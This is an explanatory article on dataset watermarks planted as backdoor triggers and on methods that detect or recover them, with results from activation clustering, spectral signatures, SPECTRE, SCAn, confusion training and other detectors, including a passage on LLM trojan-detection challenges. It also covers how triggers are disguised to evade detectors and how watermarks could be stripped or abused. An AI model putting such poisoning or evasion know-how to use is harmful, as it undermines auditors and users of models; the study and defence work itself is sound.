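# Recovering Dataset Watermark Triggers with Backdoor Detection

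## What is a dataset watermark trigger, and who would want to recover one?

A dataset watermark trigger is a pattern that the owner of a dataset hides in some of its examples before releasing it, so that a model trained on the data reacts to the pattern in a way the owner can predict. The pattern might be a small square of coloured pixels in a photograph or an odd phrase in a film review. The technique comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that a model behaves normally until a chosen signal appears and then makes a chosen mistake. A dataset owner plants the same kind of backdoor to get evidence of who has used the data. If a company's model reacts to the secret pattern, the company probably trained it on the owner's dataset.

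Owners need indirect evidence of this sort because developers usually keep their training data private, as Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATABench*. An ordinary digital watermark lets an owner recognise a copied picture, but it is little help when the developer releases only a model. Encryption would lock out the researchers for whom the owner published the data. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, therefore proposed marking the data so that the mark passes into the model. Dataset ownership verification, which other authors call dataset auditing or dataset copyright auditing, means testing whether a suspicious model learned from the protected data when outsiders cannot inspect its training set. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, also cover methods that leave the data untouched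 and look for signs that a model remembers particular examples. Those methods plant no trigger, so there is none to recover.

Someone recovering a trigger tries to work out what pattern the owner planted, starting from the training data, the queries that reach a model, or the model itself.

### A patch, a label and 500 pictures

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and dogs. Suppose its owner picks 500 pictures of things other than dogs, paints a 3×3-pixel white square in the corner of each, and changes each label to "dog". The white square is the planted trigger and "dog" is the target label. The 500 altered pictures are the watermarked samples, and their share of the dataset, 1%, is the watermarking rate.

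A network trained on this collection learns what ships and frogs look like from the other 49,500 pictures. It also learns to associate a white square in the corner with "dog", because nearly every training picture with the square is labeled "dog". The network predicts "ship" for a new picture of a ship, but "dog" for the same picture with the square added. The watermark success rate is the share of test pictures with the square added on which the model behaves as the owner expects.

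A short formula covers this kind of stamping:

x' = (1 − m)x + m·t

Here x is the original picture, t is the pattern, and m is a mask that holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the picture completely where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0, so the white square needs a mask with nine ones (for each colour channel) and zeros everywhere else. Values in between give a faint overlay; with m = 0.2, a white pattern of brightness 255 changes a pixel of brightness 100 to 131, which is easy to overlook. Full recovery of a trigger of this form means finding m, t and the target label. Text and graphs need other operations. Li and colleagues also watermarked film reviews by inserting words or sentences, and network data by attaching small subgraphs.

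Their main experiments used a watermarking rate of 10%, ten times the rate in the example above. On CIFAR-10, the solid patterns reached success rates above 99% and the faint overlays above 94%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than two percentage points. In a separate test of different rates, almost all the watermarks still had a high success rate at 1%. A low rate also helps the owner because anyone searching CIFAR-10 has 500 marked pictures to find instead of 5,000.

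A ship labelled "dog" is an obvious mistake to anyone who looks at it, and a clean-label watermark avoids the problem by changing inputs while leaving every label correct. The owner of the example dataset would mark only pictures of real dogs, and might also disturb their normal features slightly so that the network has to lean on the pattern. (Other designs go further and drop the fixed target label, or give every picture its own pattern.)

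### How the owner tests a suspicious model

The ownership test assumes that the owner has only black-box access to the model, meaning they can send it inputs and read its outputs but know nothing else about it. Li and colleagues' version has four steps.

1. The owner stamps the trigger onto a small share of the examples, sets their labels to the target label, and keeps the trigger secret.
2. The owner publishes the dataset with the watermarked samples mixed in.
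3. When a suspicious model turns up, perhaps because it performs the very task the dataset was built for, the owner takes 100 clean pictures from outside the target class, makes a stamped copy of each, and sends both versions to the model.
4. For each pair the owner records the probability that the model gives to the target label on the clean picture, P_b, and on the stamped picture, P_w, and compares the two with a paired hypothesis test.

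Pairing matters because some ships look more like dogs than others. Subtracting P_b from P_w for each picture removes the effect of any resemblance to a dog it had before it was stamped.

Under the test's null hypothesis, P_w = P_b + τ, the stamp raises the target probability by exactly the margin τ on average. Under the alternative, P_w > P_b + τ, the average increase is larger than τ. Li and colleagues set τ to 0.2, so the average gain must exceed 20 percentage points. Without a margin, a stamp that raised the probability by a thousandth on every picture could count as significant, since a paired test can detect small, consistent differences. If the average gain over n pairs is ΔP and the gains have standard deviation s, the test statistic is (ΔP − τ)/(s/√n). A gain of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4 over 100 pairs gives 7.5, far more than chance in the choice of pictures would plausibly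 produce.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true average gain were only the margin. If it is very small, the owner rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the model has the backdoor. The p-value is not the probability that the developer is innocent. The calculation treats the model as fixed and only the choice of pictures as random, so even a tiny p-value can't be used to tell how often models trained on other data would respond to the same pattern.

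Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 pictures watermarked with a solid line as the trigger. The average gain was 0.98, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁷. They also ran two controls. For a network trained on clean data, the owner's trigger produced a gain of about 0.001 and a p-value of 1. A watermarked network tested with the wrong trigger also gave a p-value of 1. These controls are convincing when an honest owner uses an arbitrary pattern, but a dishonest claimant can build a pattern to fit a model after the fact.

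The test does not need a perfect watermark. Li and colleagues derive a condition for it to succeed, in which W is the watermark success rate, β is the highest target probability on any clean test picture, and t₁₋α is the cut-off from the t-distribution at significance level α:

√(n − 1)·(W − β − τ) − t₁₋α·√(W − W²) > 0

With 100 pairs, a significance level of 5%, a margin of 0.2 and β = 0.05, the condition holds once W passes about 33%. With 20 pairs, W must pass about 45%. An owner with 100 pairs can therefore prove a case against a model in which the backdoor works only about a third of the time. For the same reason, a stranger's poor reconstruction of the trigger may still pass the owner's test.

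When a service returns only labels, not probabilities, Li and colleagues use a Wilcoxon test on the predicted labels. This gave weaker results. On a subset of the ImageNet photo collection, p-values for models trained on the watermarked data reached 0.018. The probability version is still in use. *X-Mark* (2026) applies the paired t-test to clean-label watermarks in medical images, and *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) compares stamped and clean queries for networks that learn by contrasting images instead of from labels.

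### Three results that go by the name of recovery

In the ownership test, the owner already knows the trigger and the target label. Someone who knows neither might detect that a model has a backdoor, find a functional trigger, or recover the planted trigger. People often report one of these results as if it were another.

A detector can find evidence of a backdoor without recovering its trigger. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, asked its teams only for the probability that each model contained a trojan (another word for a backdoor). Some teams computed this from statistics of the network's weights, without running the model on any input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes false alarms as a major issue throughout the programme. A network that keeps confusing two classes may just be poorly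 trained. Networks also learn shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and these can act much like planted triggers. Even a correct detection doesn't show who planted the backdoor or in which dataset.

A functional trigger is any change to the input that sets off the planted behaviour, whether or not it resembles the trigger the owner used. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) defines this formally. For a candidate change z, let g(z) be the probability that the model predicts the target label when z is applied to an input from another class. Then z is functional if g(z) reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90%. Every candidate that reaches the threshold counts equally under this definition, and the planted trigger is normally just one of them.

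In an early experiment, *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) planted ten different two-by-two-pixel triggers in ten traffic-sign classifiers, then searched each network for patches that also worked as triggers. These patches usually fell into four to six clusters per network, and only some looked like the original. The closest patch was almost identical to the planted trigger, but it was picked out by comparison with that trigger, which someone trying to recover an unknown trigger cannot do.

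*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch et al., 2026) explains why so many patterns can activate a backdoor. Training creates a region of the network's internal representations that leads to the target label, and many different pixel patterns end up in that region. On CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, alternative patterns still succeeded more than 90% of the time after defences had cut the planted trigger's success to the level of guessing. However, the method optimises a separate change for each picture and steers it with a direction computed from the planted trigger, so it doesn't show how to recover an unknown trigger. A standard adversarial attack, which searches for small changes that fool a network, did about as well without that direction. But adversarial attacks also fool networks with no backdoor, so success alone is poor evidence of having found one.

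The gap is even wider in language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, in which competitors received a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts, and had to work out triggers from the texts. One score measured whether a proposed trigger made the model produce the target text, and another, called recall, measured how closely the proposals matched the planted triggers. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), many competitors scored close to a perfect 1.0 on the first measure. The best recall was about 0.17, against 0.14 for random guesses, so even competitors who could almost always set off the planted behaviour had learned almost nothing about the planted triggers.

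### Who might try, and what they can see

What a person can recover depends heavily on what they have access to. The technical work is much the same for the honest and abusive motives in the table.

| Who | What they can see | Honest motive | Abusive motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor with the model's weights | All parameters, internal activations and outputs, but not the training data | Check a bought or downloaded model for hidden behaviour | Find a watermark in order to remove it from a copied model |
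| Auditor with only an API | Labels or probabilities for the inputs they choose to send | Check a hosted model before relying on it | Find an input that forces someone else's model into errors |
| Developer who holds the training data | Every example and label, and the whole training process | Keep poisoned or unlicensed data out of a model | Strip out the watermark and use the rest of the dataset |
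| Service that sees incoming queries | Each query and the model's response, and often the model too | Block attackers who send triggers | Spot the owner's test and spoil its result |
| Owner testing the watermark | The trigger, clean and marked copies of the data, and any models they train | Learn how easily others could find it | Prepare a false claim against an unrelated model |

The first row describes the situation TrojAI was meant to address. Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. Reese and colleagues say the programme concentrated on finished models for that reason.

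The developer has by far the most access. Shao and colleagues assume that a developer who wants to hide the use of a dataset controls everything from preprocessing to how the deployed model answers. The developer can filter queries to the finished model and refuse to answer suspicious ones, or answer them at random. Shao and colleagues treat removing watermarked samples before training differently, because it arguably protects the data by keeping the model from learning from them. But this protects only the watermarked samples. In the CIFAR-10 example, a developer who deletes the 500 marked pictures still trains on the other 49,500, and the owner can no longer use the watermark to show it.

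An honest developer can also remove a watermark by accident. Filters identify poisoned examples by their statistical traces, and an owner's watermark leaves the same traces as an attacker's backdoor.

Watermarks also create a risk for people who did nothing wrong. If a backdoor has a fixed target label, anyone who learns the trigger can use it to steer the model, as Du and colleagues warn and *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeats. This applies to every model trained on the data, including those of licensed users. Any trigger that activates the backdoor is enough for this abuse, so the difficulty of recovering the exact planted trigger gives the owner little protection.

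### How to count a detector's mistakes

Data-level detection searches for samples that contain the trigger, either in a training set or among the queries to a model. Model-level detection determines from a trained model alone whether it has a backdoor. In each case, the false-positive rate is the share of clean samples or models that the detector flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of trigger-bearing samples or backdoored models that it misses.

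Because so few samples are watermarked, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged samples are clean. Suppose we run a detector with a 5% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate on the 50,000 pictures, 500 of which are marked. It finds 450 of the marked pictures and wrongly flags 2,475 clean ones, so only about 15% of the flagged pictures carry the trigger.

A detector's performance on individual samples does not show how well it will work on models or whole datasets. A detector that misses half of 500 marked pictures still finds 250 with the same white square in the corner, which is enough to reveal the watermark. A false-positive rate of 1% is low, but it produces about 500 flags in an unmarked dataset of 50,000 pictures. Anyone who took those flags as a sign of a watermark would find one in every dataset. A model-level detector can be right about every model it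 examines and still not help identify a single marked picture.

Model-level detectors can look more reliable on test collections than they would be where backdoors are rare. The TrojAI evaluators built 19,264 models, and roughly half had trojans. If only ten of 1,000 models had a backdoor, a detector with the same 5% false-positive and 10% false-negative rates would correctly flag nine models and falsely flag about 50. Du and colleagues describe a false positive in an ownership dispute as an innocent model owner marked as an infringer, and a false negative as an infringer who gets away.

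Both error rates depend on the threshold the user sets for an alarm. Researchers often avoid choosing one by reporting the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of positive cases detected against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a backdoored model, scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect classification, and 0.5 means random guessing (*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, 2025). TrojAI first ranked its teams by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, and found that they spent much of their effort adjusting probabilities. It then switched to AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

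An AUC figure is incomplete without the number of cases behind it and the false-positive rate the user can tolerate. One TrojAI round on language models had six clean and six backdoored models in its test set. That makes 36 clean-backdoored pairs, so a single pair in the wrong order lowers the AUC by almost 0.03. The false-positive rate matters because a detector can have a high AUC and still flag many clean pictures first. If a detector ranks all 500 marked pictures just below the most suspicious-looking 5% of 49,500 clean ones, its AUC is 0.95, but the first 2,475 pictures it flags are all clean.

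## How can watermarked samples be found in a training set?

A developer who suspects a watermark has every picture and label but doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Searching the pixels directly rarely works, because a small square in the corner is a minor difference compared with the many other ways photographs differ. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tried this on MNIST, a collection of plain handwritten digits. They added a corner pattern to 10% of the pictures in each class, then sorted the pictures into two groups by their raw pixels. Even with such simple images, only 58.6% were sorted correctly.

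Most detectors begin by training a network on the suspect data, including any watermarked samples. To predict "dog" for a ship image stamped with the trigger, the network has to learn the trigger, which leaves traces that a searcher can measure. The searcher can then discard the network.

Nearly all the evidence comes from work on malicious backdoors. The TrojAI programme adds little because Reese and colleagues placed the search for poisoned data outside its initial scope. The figures come from academic papers, most of which propose their own detectors.

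### Activation clustering

Each layer of a network turns a picture into a new list of numbers, called the picture's activations or representation in that layer. The network computes the label from the activations in its last hidden layer. It labels both a picture of a dog and a stamped picture of a ship "dog", but it responds to fur and ears in the first and to a hull and a white square in the second. Activation clustering, a method from Chen and colleagues, tests for that difference.

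1. Train a network on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Run every training picture through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Separate the pictures by class.
4. Within each class, compress each list of activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which finds a few statistically independent directions in the data.
5. Split the class in two with k-means, which assigns each picture to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats.
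6. Decide whether either group carries a trigger.

The last step is the hardest, because k-means splits a class into two groups even if it has no poisoned pictures. One clue is the relative size of the groups. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while most classes with 15% poisoned pictures split 85/15. Another clue is the silhouette score, which is high when pictures are much closer to their own group than to the other. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones 0.13 or more, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

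Chen and colleagues got the best results from a slower check, exclusionary reclassification. The searcher removes a group of pictures, trains a new network on the rest, and uses it to classify the removed ones. If the network classifies pictures labeled "dog" as ships, their labels were wrong and the group is suspect.

With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clusters correctly separated 99.97% of images into poisoned and clean. On film reviews, the method found every poisoned review, and a list of the smaller cluster's most typical words included the trigger.

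The method did much worse in later tests. In *PiDAn* (2022), clean and poisoned classes both had silhouette scores between 0.08 and 0.14, so no threshold could separate them. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) retested the method on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the dataset poisoned, and the method found none of the poisoned images. With some random seeds, it also raised false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 data.

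The failure at 10% looks odd, because more marked pictures ought to be easier to find. But the share that matters is the one within the target class. If p is the watermarking rate and q is the target class's original share of the dataset, the marked share of the class is

p/(q + p)

For the 500 stamped pictures in the CIFAR-10 example, this is 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. At a watermarking rate of 10%, it is 0.10/0.20, or half. A clean class also produces two groups of equal size, so a rule that flags the smaller group would not work. The 2026 paper offers this as a possible explanation but leaves open whether k-means divides the class this way. Li and colleagues used a 10% rate in their main watermarking experiments.

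### Spectral signatures

Clustering asks whether a class falls into two groups. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, instead give each picture a score for how far it lies from the class average in one particular direction. Let h_i be the representation of picture i and h̄ the average representation of its class. Subtracting h̄ from every h_i centres the class at zero. The searcher stacks the centred representations into a matrix and computes its top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the class is most spread out. The score is the squared projection onto that direction:

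τ_i = ((h_i − h̄) · v)²

The pictures with the highest scores are the suspects.

This works because a minority of marked pictures increases the variance of the class in one direction. Suppose a share ε of the class carries the trigger, and let Δ be the difference between the average marked and average clean representations. The marked pictures then add ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If the averages are 5 units apart and ε is 9%, the extra variance is about 2. If the natural variance of dog pictures is at most 1 in every direction, the top singular vector will point roughly along Δ.

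At ε = 1% the extra variance drops to 0.25, so an ordinary difference between dog images, such as light versus dark backgrounds, may well create more variance in the class than the trigger does. If it does, v points along that difference, and images with unusual backgrounds get the highest scores.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At ε = 9% the averages must be about 8σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they describe its constant as somewhat arbitrary. The dependence on ε is what counts: a tenfold cut in the marked share roughly triples the separation that the guarantee requires.

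Very high rates also make detection harder, for a different reason. After centring, the clean average lies ε‖Δ‖ from zero and the marked average (1 − ε)‖Δ‖. At 9%, the marked average is about ten times as far from zero as the clean one, so its squared score is about 100 times as large. At 50%, the two distances are equal and the score no longer separates the groups. That would account for the AUC of 0.545, barely above chance, for spectral signatures at a 10% poisoning rate in the 2026 retest.

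Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with triggers made of a single pixel or a small shape. When they added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, the method missed at most seven. When they added 250, it often found them all, but it missed 57 in one case where the backdoor was weak. The searcher has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method then removes 1.5 times that many from every class, including the clean ones.

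Results on other data vary a lot. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) found spectral signatures among the better defences on CIFAR-10 but useless on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. *PiDAn* removed the 15% of images with the highest scores, which caught fewer than half of the poisoned images in ImageNet and fewer than 30% in GTSRB. One direction is not always enough for networks that read program code, so *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) scores each example by the length of its projection onto the top ten singular vectors. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes the method for code and reports triggers that worked every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

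### SPECTRE and SCAn

The spectral method's weakness at low poisoning rates is a practical problem because a backdoor needs fewer poisoned pictures to work than the method needs to detect it. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. With 125 poisoned pictures, the backdoor worked 63% of the time. The spectral method failed when there were 64 to 256 poisoned pictures, removing so many clean ones that the retrained network had a stronger backdoor than before.

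Hayase and colleagues whiten the data, rescaling it so that clean pictures vary equally in every direction. A shift of 2 units is easy to miss in a direction where clean pictures have a standard deviation of 3, but obvious where the standard deviation is 0.5. Whitening divides each shift by the standard deviation, giving 0.67 and 4. The researchers found that triggers commonly produce shifts in low-variance directions, which whitening magnifies.

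The mean and covariance of the clean pictures are unknown because the marked ones are mixed in. SPECTRE uses robust estimators for both, formulas whose results a small share of outliers can't change much. These need a lot of data, and Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 numbers for each picture but only about 5,000 pictures in a class. They therefore kept only the top k singular directions before estimating. A poor choice of k can ruin the result, so they added a procedure for choosing it.

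SPECTRE then scores each whitened picture h̃_i with

τ_i = h̃_iᵀ Q h̃_i / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened pictures, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue, and I is the identity matrix, which Σ̃ would roughly equal if every picture were clean. The number α sets how strongly the score favours directions with unexpected variance. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and as α grows the score approaches the squared projection onto the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In a test with 500 poisoned pictures, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 in the data, while using α = 4 left none. With 250 poisoned pictures split between two trigger pixels, the same change cut the number missed from 97 to 30.

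SCAn deals with ordinary variation by comparing classes. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Demon in the Variant* that earlier defences assumed the trigger would dominate a picture's representation. SCAn treats each representation as a fixed identity for the class plus a variation, and assumes the variation follows the same pattern in every class. For example, poor lighting should change a dog picture in much the same way as a ship picture. According to BackdoorBench's documentation page *detection_pretrain.scan*, SCAn first estimates the class identities and the shared variation using expectation-maximisation, an iterative fitting procedure. It then uses a likelihood-ratio test to check, for each class, whether two identities explain the pictures much better than one. If they do, SCAn treats the class as suspect and uses the two identities to split its pictures into two groups.

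A class-by-class test removes nothing from clean classes, but it depends on identifying the right class. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested SCAn against twelve kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10. In seven cases, all with poisoning rates of 1% or 2%, SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class and so found none of the poisoned pictures. In the other five, four of which had a poisoning rate of 5%, it found between 90% and 100% of the poisoned pictures with no false positives.

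### Methods that retrain the network

The methods so far examine a network after ordinary training. Confusion training, which Qi and colleagues published in 2023, changes the training itself so that the network responds differently to marked and clean pictures. The searcher needs a small set of trusted clean pictures and gives them deliberately wrong labels, changing the labels as training proceeds. Real dogs are labelled "dog" in the suspect dataset but "ship" or "frog" in the trusted set, so the network can't reliably link the look of a dog to the label "dog". No trusted picture has a white square, so the network can still learn that a white square means "dog". Any picture whose label the network still predicts correctly may therefore be marked.

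ASSET (Pan et al., also from 2023) detects marked pictures by their training loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to a picture's label. It first trains the network to lower the loss on a small trusted set, then to raise it on the whole suspect dataset. The two steps roughly cancel for clean pictures, because these resemble the trusted set. Only the second step affects marked pictures, so they end up with a high loss.

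Both methods need trusted pictures that are clean, and a developer whose only source is the watermarked dataset may not have any. If the developer takes 30 pictures at random from the "dog" class of the CIFAR-10 example, where one in eleven carries the square, the chance that at least one is marked is about 94%.

### Learning speed and loss

Networks usually learn a trigger faster than they learn natural classes, because a trigger such as a white square is always the same, while pictures of dogs vary. Anti-backdoor learning uses this difference. As *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* describes it, the method trains for a few epochs (passes through the data), sets aside the pictures with especially low loss, and continues training without them. At the end, it trains the network to misclassify those pictures, which removes the network's response to the trigger.

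The loss is typically −log(P), where P is the probability the network gives to the picture's label. A stamped ship that the network already calls "dog" with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01, while a difficult real dog at 50% has a loss of 0.69. But many real dogs are easy to classify, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean pictures end up with losses as low as the poisoned ones. To separate them, its method keeps the half of the dataset with the lowest loss and trains the network to do badly on the other half, which is mostly clean. When the pictures are ranked by loss again, more of the poisoned ones are at the bottom, and the 10,000 with the lowest loss are used to start the next round.

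One round would not be enough for a sparse watermark. If 500 of 50,000 pictures were marked, a ranking that put all 500 among the lowest 10,000 would still leave that group 95% unmarked.

In *Did You Train on My Dataset?*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran a related check on an actual clean-label dataset watermark. They looked for watermarked samples among the 1% of training samples on which the network was least confident. The detectability score was only 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and lower on five other datasets. A second test flagged pictures that an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, rebuilt badly. Its score on CIFAR-10 was 1.3%.

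They present these results as evidence that the watermark is hard to find, but in the confidence test they wrongly looked among the samples the network was least confident about. By their own account, the network had memorised the trigger and so was confident about the marked samples. Anti-backdoor learning is designed to find such samples, but they did not try it. They also did not try activation clustering or spectral signatures.

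### Error rates in recent comparisons

Two 2026 papers compare many of these detectors on the same data. Each also introduces a new detector, which performs best on most of the tests.

SCR, published by Yang and colleagues in November 2026, uses 30 trusted pictures per class. For each training picture, it finds the mix of trusted representations from the same class that is closest to the picture's own representation, then subtracts that mix. This removes most ordinary variation, and the differences that remain for marked pictures tend to point in the same direction. SCR measures the strength of this common shift in each class and, in classes where it is far above the median, flags the pictures that lie far along it.

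The first table gives their results as true-positive rate / false-positive rate, in percent. "Missed" means SCAn did not identify the poisoned class. The share of the target class is calculated from the class sizes. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of 5,000 pictures each, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 500, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 500. Adap-Blend is a faint overlay that Qi and colleagues designed to evade detectors that look for internal differences, and BAAT uses a natural-looking attribute as the trigger.

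| Trigger | Dataset | Watermarking rate | Marked share of target class | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | missed | 94.8 / 0.05 | 95.2 / 4.0 | 98.2 / 1.0 |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 96.4 / 0 | 99.8 / 0 | 100 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.1 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 90.0 / 0 | 53.6 / 2.4 | 96.8 / 3.2 | 99.9 / 1.4 |
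| Disguised overlay (Adap-Blend) | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | missed | 83.4 / 0.2 | 0 / 5.6 | 98.6 / 3.6 |
| Clean-label stripes (SIG) | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | missed | 99.8 / 0 | 99.4 / 3.3 | 100 / 1.7 |
| Clean-label attribute (BAAT) | CIFAR-100 | 0.1% | 10% | missed | 100 / 0 | 98.0 / 1.8 | 100 / 0.1 |
| Faint overlay (Blended) | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 50% | 99.6 / 0 | 20.2 / 0.8 | 100 / 1.1 | 100 / 0.6 |
| Small patch (BadNets) | CIFAR-100 | 5% | 83% | 95.6 / 0 | 82.8 / 0.9 | 77.8 / 1.0 | 99.4 / 0.5 |
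| Disguised overlay (Adap-Blend) | Tiny ImageNet | 0.3% | 38% | missed | 56.0 / 0.1 | 85.0 / 3.9 | 98.7 / 0.3 |
| Clean-label attribute (BAAT) | Tiny ImageNet | 0.25% | 50% | missed | 40.4 / 0.2 | 0 / 1.7 | 100 / 0.3 |

The SPECTRE column overstates how well the method would work in a real search, because Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the exact number of poisoned pictures, neither of which a real searcher would have. In most rows it flags that number of pictures in total, which keeps its false-positive rate low however well it chooses them. On CIFAR-100 with a 5% patch, the target class holds about 3,000 pictures, and 2,500 of them carry the trigger. Picking 2,500 from that class at random would find about 83% of the marked ones, so SPECTRE's 82.8% is no better than chance. SPECTRE had the same help on CIFAR-10 at 1%, but its 94.8% there is a real success because the marked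 pictures are a minority of the target class.

SCR's figures come mostly from triggers with success rates above 80%. Yang and colleagues left out three clean-label attacks on the two datasets with more classes because their success rates were too low. But a watermark can prove ownership with a much lower success rate. On Tiny ImageNet, Tang, Feng and colleagues marked 10% of the target class with a patch that worked only 52% of the time, and the ownership test succeeded on every trial. The comparison contains little evidence on how well SCR, or any other detector, finds watermarks that weak.

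The other comparison, from *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses datasets with classes of unequal size. The RPP detector adds random noise to a picture several times and measures the average change in the network's probabilities. A trigger tends to hold the prediction steady, so RPP flags a picture if its probabilities change less than those of nearly all of 100 trusted clean pictures. In the second table, the largest class of CIFAR-10 is twice the size of the others, except in the last row, where it is 100 times the size. Lin and colleagues made sure that the trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time in every case.

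| Trigger | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Anti-backdoor learning | Confusion training | ASSET | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 56.1 / 16.1 | 55.6 / 1.2 | 23.6 / 2.6 | 75.1 / 12.6 | 53.3 / 31.4 | 96.7 / 3.2 |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | 42.7 / 13.5 | 57.9 / 9.6 | 36.2 / 8.0 | 84.3 / 10.2 | 55.1 / 27.6 | 89.5 / 9.3 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 58.3 / 6.7 | 60.0 / 8.2 | 60.3 / 11.5 | 92.5 / 15.7 | 81.1 / 16.4 | 90.6 / 8.8 |
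| Clean-label stripes (SIG) | 66.7 / 16.3 | 62.1 / 25.2 | 10.9 / 3.2 | 90.1 / 37.6 | 62.2 / 36.4 | 93.0 / 4.7 |
| Disguised overlay (Adap-Blend) | 21.3 / 12.6 | 16.1 / 3.9 | 10.3 / 4.7 | 77.2 / 8.5 | 65.9 / 22.8 | 86.7 / 11.2 |
| Optimised clean-label (Narcissus) | 3.6 / 21.6 | 8.3 / 7.7 | 0 / 0.5 | 10.6 / 16.3 | 89.0 / 6.2 | 95.6 / 16.9 |
| Small patch, very unequal classes | 39.2 / 0.4 | 29.7 / 5.3 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 14.0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 9.2 |

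RPP has a mathematical limit on its false-positive rate, about 6% for the settings Lin and colleagues used. The rates they measured often exceed this limit, reaching 29.6% in one set of CIFAR-10 tests. The limit assumes that the trusted pictures and the clean training pictures are interchangeable. They probably aren't, because the network has trained only on the training pictures, and networks tend to give steadier predictions for pictures they have seen.

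The two papers report very different results for confusion training. It found none of the samples watermarked with the disguised overlay on CIFAR-10 in Yang and colleagues' test, but 77% of them in Lin and colleagues'. The tests used different class sizes and may also have differed in trigger details and tuning. A developer who relied only on confusion training could therefore conclude that a watermarked dataset was clean.

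Activation clustering and spectral signatures are older methods that now find little more than half of the watermarked images, even when the trigger is an ordinary patch and the classes are only mildly imbalanced. That can still be enough to expose a fixed trigger, and neither method needs trusted data. But if they find nothing, that is only weak evidence that the dataset has no watermark.

### Clean labels and deliberate disguise

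A mislabeled watermarked image differs from the others in its labeled class because it carries the trigger and shows a different kind of object. Chen and colleagues suggest that much of activation clustering's success comes from the second difference, since poisoned images still resemble their original class. For example, a ship image with the trigger and the label "dog" is easy to separate from real dog images because the network has learned to tell ships from dogs.

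A clean-label watermark removes that difference. Exclusionary reclassification should then fail, because a network trained without the marked dog images will still classify them as dogs, so the check will not flag them.

Detection can then rely only on the trigger's effect on the representation, which varies between triggers. SIG's stripes are strong enough that SPECTRE and confusion training found over 99% of the marked pictures in Yang and colleagues' test. Narcissus uses a pattern optimised so that the network responds to it much as it does to the target class. In Lin and colleagues' test, activation clustering found 3.6% of the Narcissus pictures and spectral signatures found 8.3%. ASSET found 89%, its best result for any trigger in the table, which suggests that changing the training can reveal marked pictures that the finished representation does not.

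A low overall watermarking rate gives limited protection against detection. The clean-label BAAT trigger on CIFAR-100 was in only 50 of 50,000 images, but those 50 made up 10% of a class, and SPECTRE found all of them with its usual help. An owner who wants to hide the watermark has to keep the marked share of the target class small, which is easiest when the class is large.

The representation-based detectors all assume latent separability, which means that marked and clean pictures with the same label occupy different regions of the network's internal space. Qi and colleagues showed that whoever plants the trigger can weaken this separation by changing only the training data.

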